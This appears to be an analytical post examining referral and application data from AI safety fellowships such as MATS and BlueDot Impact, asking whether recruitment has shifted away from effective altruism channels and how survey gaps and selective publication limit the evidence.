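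Fellowships can't use public profiles to fill in missing referral sources, because the profiles don't show how people heard of a program. They could contact a random sample of the people who left the referral question blank, or make the question compulsory. ML Safety Scholars got a 100% response to an anonymous graduation survey by paying stipends only to students who confirmed that they had completed it. However, compulsory questions produce some careless answers, and a graduation survey leaves out people who dropped out.

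### Response rates in alumni surveys

Only 46% of alumni answered MATS's 2024 survey, so the share of all alumni it covered who would have taken part without a stipend could be anywhere from 14% to 68%. Committed alumni may have been more willing to respond, in which case the true share would be below the 30% found among respondents.

MATS gives no response rate for its 2025 survey. It also counted some blank answers as "no", so someone who skipped the question about funding was counted as having received none. If a program did this with referral answers, everyone who skipped the question would count as coming from outside EA. In the example above, the program would report an EA share of 30% instead of 50%.

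Programs often omit response rates. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's training programs and found that only two published a response rate for the surveys behind their claims about what participants went on to do. None published a comparison group, such as applicants who had narrowly missed a place. The audit covered only outcome surveys, not referral questions, but programs have more reason to document their alumni's careers, which funders care about, than how applicants heard of them.

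Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that his program tries to share a lot of data, and asked what else would be useful. He said Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but had not published the results. He thought AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had less incentive to do so. When others objected that outside evaluation is normally better, he agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable, but said people with the right expertise were hard to hire.

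ML4Good, which was not among the 17, said the audit had encouraged it to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and an attempt to account for people who hadn't replied. Before it was published, outsiders couldn't tell from the lack of a public figure whether one existed.

### Which figures programs publish

Programs also choose which referral figures to release. The chart MATS published in 2023, for example, supported the case MATS was making to its critics. A program trying to attract government funding might have more reason to publish a chart showing few referrals from EA.

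Suppose ten programs measure their EA share over two years, and it rises at five and falls at five. If only the programs with a fall publish, readers will see five declines and no increases, even if every published number is correct. There is no evidence that AI safety programs have done this, and a lack of time to write up the figures is a likelier explanation for most of the gaps. But a program that is proud of reaching new people is more likely to make time to publish its figures.

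## The argument that recruitment has moved away from effective altruist channels

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving has the impression that people now often come to AI safety directly, where before 2023 more of them came through effective altruism (EA). Referral data could support this, but only if four things are true:

1. A smaller share of applicants names EA channels than in 2023.
2. Programs measured that share in a comparable way each time.
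3. The EA answers haven't simply moved to channels with other names that people from the movement run.
4. The change carries through to the people who get places.

Outsiders can't check whether the share has fallen, because no fellowship appears to have published breakdowns of its own applicants for two years. The MATS and ERA charts from 2023 have no percentages in the text, and neither program has published a later chart. The only published figures that look like a fall are the Long-Term Future Fund's 50–60% in 2023 and BlueDot's 20% in 2024, but the two organizations sorted the answers differently.

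A defender of the argument could fairly reply that a big enough change would show up even in badly matched data. Rewording a question can move the EA share by tens of percentage points, but it probably wouldn't move EA groups from the top of a list of channels to the bottom, so even a rough second chart from MATS would help a lot. Without one, the case for a fall in the EA share depends on indirect evidence, mainly the growth in applications.

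### MATS application counts

MATS had 461 applicants in summer 2023. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reported 429 for the following winter, of whom MATS accepted 15%. The later counts are from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The last column compares each round with the same season a year earlier, because winter rounds attract fewer people.

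| Round | Applications | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | +157% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | +105% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | +23% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | +48% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | +52% |

If half of the summer 2023 applicants, about 230 people, had come through EA channels, and those channels had sent the same number in summer 2025, their share would have dropped to 16%. They would have had to send 727 people to keep their half. Local groups and conferences seem unlikely to have tripled the number of people they sent in two years, though 80,000 Hours, which reaches people online, might have.

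The counts don't all measure the same thing, however. MATS calls the last five "completed applications", but what people had to complete seems to have changed. For summer 2025, Kidd said MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who filled in the first form and about 7% of those who finished every stage. MATS accepted roughly 100 people that summer, which is about 7% of the 1,454 in the table, so that figure is almost certainly the number who finished every stage. About 2,300 people would have filled in the first form.

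The summer 2026 figure is a count of first forms, including seven duplicates. Without the duplicates, it matches the 2,203 people who MATS says entered the first stage. Measured by first forms, the pool fell from about 2,300 to about 2,200 in a year, so the 52% rise in the last row may only reflect a change in what MATS counted. But the two first forms may have differed in length, so the fall doesn't prove that interest had stopped growing.

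The growth between 2023 and 2025, from 461 to 1,454, is better supported. Applicants in the early rounds mostly had to answer demanding questions from individual mentors, so both figures probably count people who finished a long application. Some of the later growth comes from the returning applicants MATS counted in summer 2026. Applicants in summer 2023 could have returned from only two earlier open rounds.

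### Where the growth could have come from

In *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, Kidd (2025) wrote that MATS applications were growing by 70% a year and asked whether AI safety itself was growing at that rate. A few months later, on The Cognitive Revolution, he gave a range of 40% to 70% and contrasted it with an estimate that the field was growing by about 25% a year.

That difference is some evidence that applicants were hearing about MATS from new sources. If people in the field had kept recommending MATS at the same rate, and nothing else had changed, the number of applicants would have grown from 461 to about 720 by summer 2025. The actual number was twice that. Either people in the field were recommending MATS much more often or applicants were hearing about it from somewhere else.

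Paid advertising can't explain much of this. Kidd said on the podcast in early 2026 that MATS had only just started to advertise. It had sponsored some podcasts and NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, but applications had already tripled by then.

BlueDot Impact is a more likely source. A BlueDot staff member told Kidd that applications to its courses were growing 4.7-fold a year, and Kidd thought its advertising was probably the reason. If 10% of MATS applicants came from BlueDot one year, and their number then grew 4.7-fold while the whole MATS pool grew by 70%, BlueDot would account for 28% of applicants the next year. The share from EA groups would shrink even if they sent more people than before, though some of the BlueDot students would originally have come from EA groups.

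### A LinkedIn advert written by an EA organizer

On May 22, 2026, a former Google employee posted a "Plea to the Laid-off" on LinkedIn, pointing tech workers toward AI safety. Within 24 hours, 27 people had asked for a call. BlueDot gave the author a small grant to run the post as an advert for 12 days. By June 2, LinkedIn had shown it about 118,000 times, according to the author's account, *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* (2026). BlueDot knew of five course applications that credited the post, about one for every 24,000 times it was shown.

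The author is also an effective altruism (EA) organizer in San Francisco, with funding from Coefficient Giving, although this project was separate. An applicant who saw the post and answered "LinkedIn" would have heard of the course from an EA organizer, in an advert BlueDot Impact paid for. Anyone sorting the answers would reasonably file this one under social media. BlueDot's 2024 survey followed up "LinkedIn" answers but didn't ask who had shared the course, so it wouldn't have revealed the organizer either.

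EA's share of the referrals reported on a form can therefore fall while EA organizers do as much recruiting as ever. The best reply is that who was reached matters more than who recruited them. The organizer had expected callers who were already convinced that AI was dangerous, but many needed an introduction to the field. Those who had worked in trust and safety, which deals with abuse and harmful content on online platforms, tended to think AI safety was more of the same. These callers were new to the field regardless of who had written the post. A program checking whether it reaches new people can reasonably count them under LinkedIn, but the same count would mislead anyone trying to learn how recruitment would fare without EA organizers.

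Some of these newcomers may later be counted in referral data as EA recruits. The organizer advised a caller in London to start with coaching from EA UK, and brought an organizer from New York's EA group into a call with someone who lived there. If one of those groups tells them about a fellowship, they could truthfully name the group on the application form, and the referral data would not show that LinkedIn had come first.

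The organizer hadn't tracked the links in the post, so didn't know how many people had gone on to BlueDot or 80,000 Hours. A July update mentioned one mid-career professional who had won a place in a security residency.

### Other accounts of newcomers

Eighteen experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety gave interviews about the experience in 2026. They had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as law, government and healthcare. Five thought that public discussion of AI risk was now reaching people well outside the existing community, at the same time as job losses in government and big tech companies left many of them looking for work with a purpose. Organizations also described a rush of applicants, and one had received 670 applications for a single job.

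This fits the idea that the field has new sources of recruits. But most of the 18 came forward because of an earlier article by the same interviewers, so they were already following discussions of AI safety careers. The interviews were also mainly about obstacles, many of which concerned jobs rather than fellowships. The published account doesn't record how each person first heard of the programs they applied to.

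Even less data is available on other channels. No program appears to have published how many of its 2025 or 2026 applicants came through X, podcasts, university courses or staff at AI companies.

### Complaints that the fellows have changed

In 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that by the end of a MATS program half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagreed, judging by the fellows he had met, but he would bet that the average fellow now spent much more time on machine learning experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier. He attributed this change to MATS's mentors, more of whom now did empirical research and fewer of whom did theory, and he considered it an improvement.

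Simon Lermen, a fellow in summer 2023 and summer 2025, thought Habryka was partly right. Some people in his second cohort seemed never to have thought much about existential risk. He also believed that safety researchers in general were reading less of the field's early writers, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. He suggested that MATS test applicants on the basic arguments, without internet access.

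This could mean that fewer fellows now come from LessWrong and EA groups, where people are more likely to have read Yudkowsky, but Lermen's account gives reasons to doubt it. He thought that fellows with very strong views about AI risk had been the exception in 2023 too. When he polled the 2025 cohort about Yudkowsky's new book, a significant minority seemed to have preordered it.

He also remembered having to take an online course on AI safety before the 2023 program, which was not required in 2025. Rocket and colleagues explain that MATS dropped the course in winter 2023–24, partly because fellows had criticized it, and replaced it with strategy discussions during the program. Later fellows might therefore have known less of the early literature even if they had been recruited through the same channels.

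Kidd's explanation doesn't involve recruitment channels either. Mentors choose their own fellows, and one who needs experiments run will look for a strong programmer. By one commenter's count, six mentors in an early cohort worked on roughly the question of what it means for something to be an agent, while only two did in the latest cohort, which had more mentors overall. If mentors had changed what they were looking for, the fellows could have changed a great deal without any change in the applicants.

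Neither man said how the fellows had heard of MATS, and what people have read is weak evidence of how they heard of it. A good programmer in an EA group may never have read Christiano, while a mathematician who saw the program on a mailing list may have read all of Christiano's work.

Kidd also said that mentors' ratings of fellows had consistently risen. MATS found that average ratings were almost flat, between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026, so any improvement must have come earlier or been too small to show. Ratings are also no better than reading habits as evidence of where the fellows came from.

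### Whether newcomers get places

If a program accepts people from EA channels at a higher rate than other applicants, their share of fellows can fall much less than their share of applicants. Some programs seem to select for things people learn in those channels.

The Lateral Workshop, a three-day program for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, received more than 700 applications for its first cohort. Jacob, who reviewed them, wrote that the most common failing by far was that applicants hadn't absorbed the field's priorities. The workshop decided to interview nearly everyone who could state those priorities clearly. For people who couldn't, he recommended starting with LessWrong, the 80,000 Hours podcast or the scenarios of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. His list of next steps also included an EA conference in New York.

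A newcomer from LinkedIn would therefore have been at a disadvantage against someone who had read LessWrong for a year, and following much of the advice on catching up means using broad EA channels. Hiring may work similarly. In the 2026 interviews, five people on the hiring side described questions about values that tested how well candidates knew the community, for instance by asking about events they had attended.

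The best reply comes from summer 2026 data. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the number of earlier ties applicants had to AI safety mattered little for either invitations to a work test or interview or the final rankings. Their views on AI risk mattered more: mentors invited 31% of the highest-scoring fifth and 16% of the lowest. But views are easier to acquire than a history in the field, and Jacob thought that learning the field's priorities wouldn't take very long, so newcomers may face a barrier, but not a high one.

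MATS's analysis recommended that, from autumn 2026, mentors be shown which applicants had a reference from an AI safety organization. This would probably help people who already had contacts in the field. If MATS followed the advice, the share of fellows from AI safety and EA channels could rise again in the same round that those channels' share of applicants fell.

### Three rival explanations

Even two well-matched charts would need interpreting, because EA channels may have grown along with everything else, applicants may avoid mentioning EA, or AI safety may have built its own channels out of EA ones. The table compares how each of these would affect the data with how a real shift would. The broad EA share here includes BlueDot.

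| Explanation | Number naming narrow EA channels | Narrow EA share | Broad EA share | Share with earlier involvement in EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment really has shifted | Grows slowly or not at all | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| EA channels grew as fast as the rest | Grows with the pool | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Applicants avoid naming EA | Lags behind the pool | Falls | Falls | Steady, if the question is anonymous |
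| AI safety built its own channels out of EA ones | Lags behind the pool | Falls | Steady | Steady at first |

The narrow share falls in three of the four rows, so a program that published only that figure would leave the question open.

Recruitment would still have shifted if EA channels grew, but more slowly than the others. Program staff who saw only the percentages, however, might conclude that EA groups were in decline and stop working with them. Publishing the number of answers next to each percentage would prevent this mistake.

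The idea that applicants avoid naming EA has some support, because they clearly adjust what they say. Jacob noticed some who seemed to be guessing at the "correct" answers. One of the professionals interviewed in 2026 described the same experience differently depending on whether an organization seemed to care more about competence or shared values. But the applicants Jacob noticed were presumably trying to sound like insiders, and hiding an EA connection probably wouldn't help them do that. Avoidance seems more likely at a program that presents itself as academic or governmental. A program could test for it by asking applicants again how they heard of it, in an anonymous survey after decisions are sent, or by checking whether its tracked link on the EA Forum still brought in as many people as before.

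The explanation with the most evidence is that AI safety built its own channels. The evidence is BlueDot's origins and the large share of its March 2024 intake that came through broad EA channels. As BlueDot's courses grow, more fellowship applicants can name BlueDot as their source and fewer need to name EA.

An apparent shift away from effective altruist (EA) channels could also become a real one over time. BlueDot's adverts reach people with no connection to the movement, and if enough of them take its courses, a referral from BlueDot will no longer indicate an EA connection. BlueDot's applications have multiplied since its last published breakdown, so that breakdown can't show how far this has gone.
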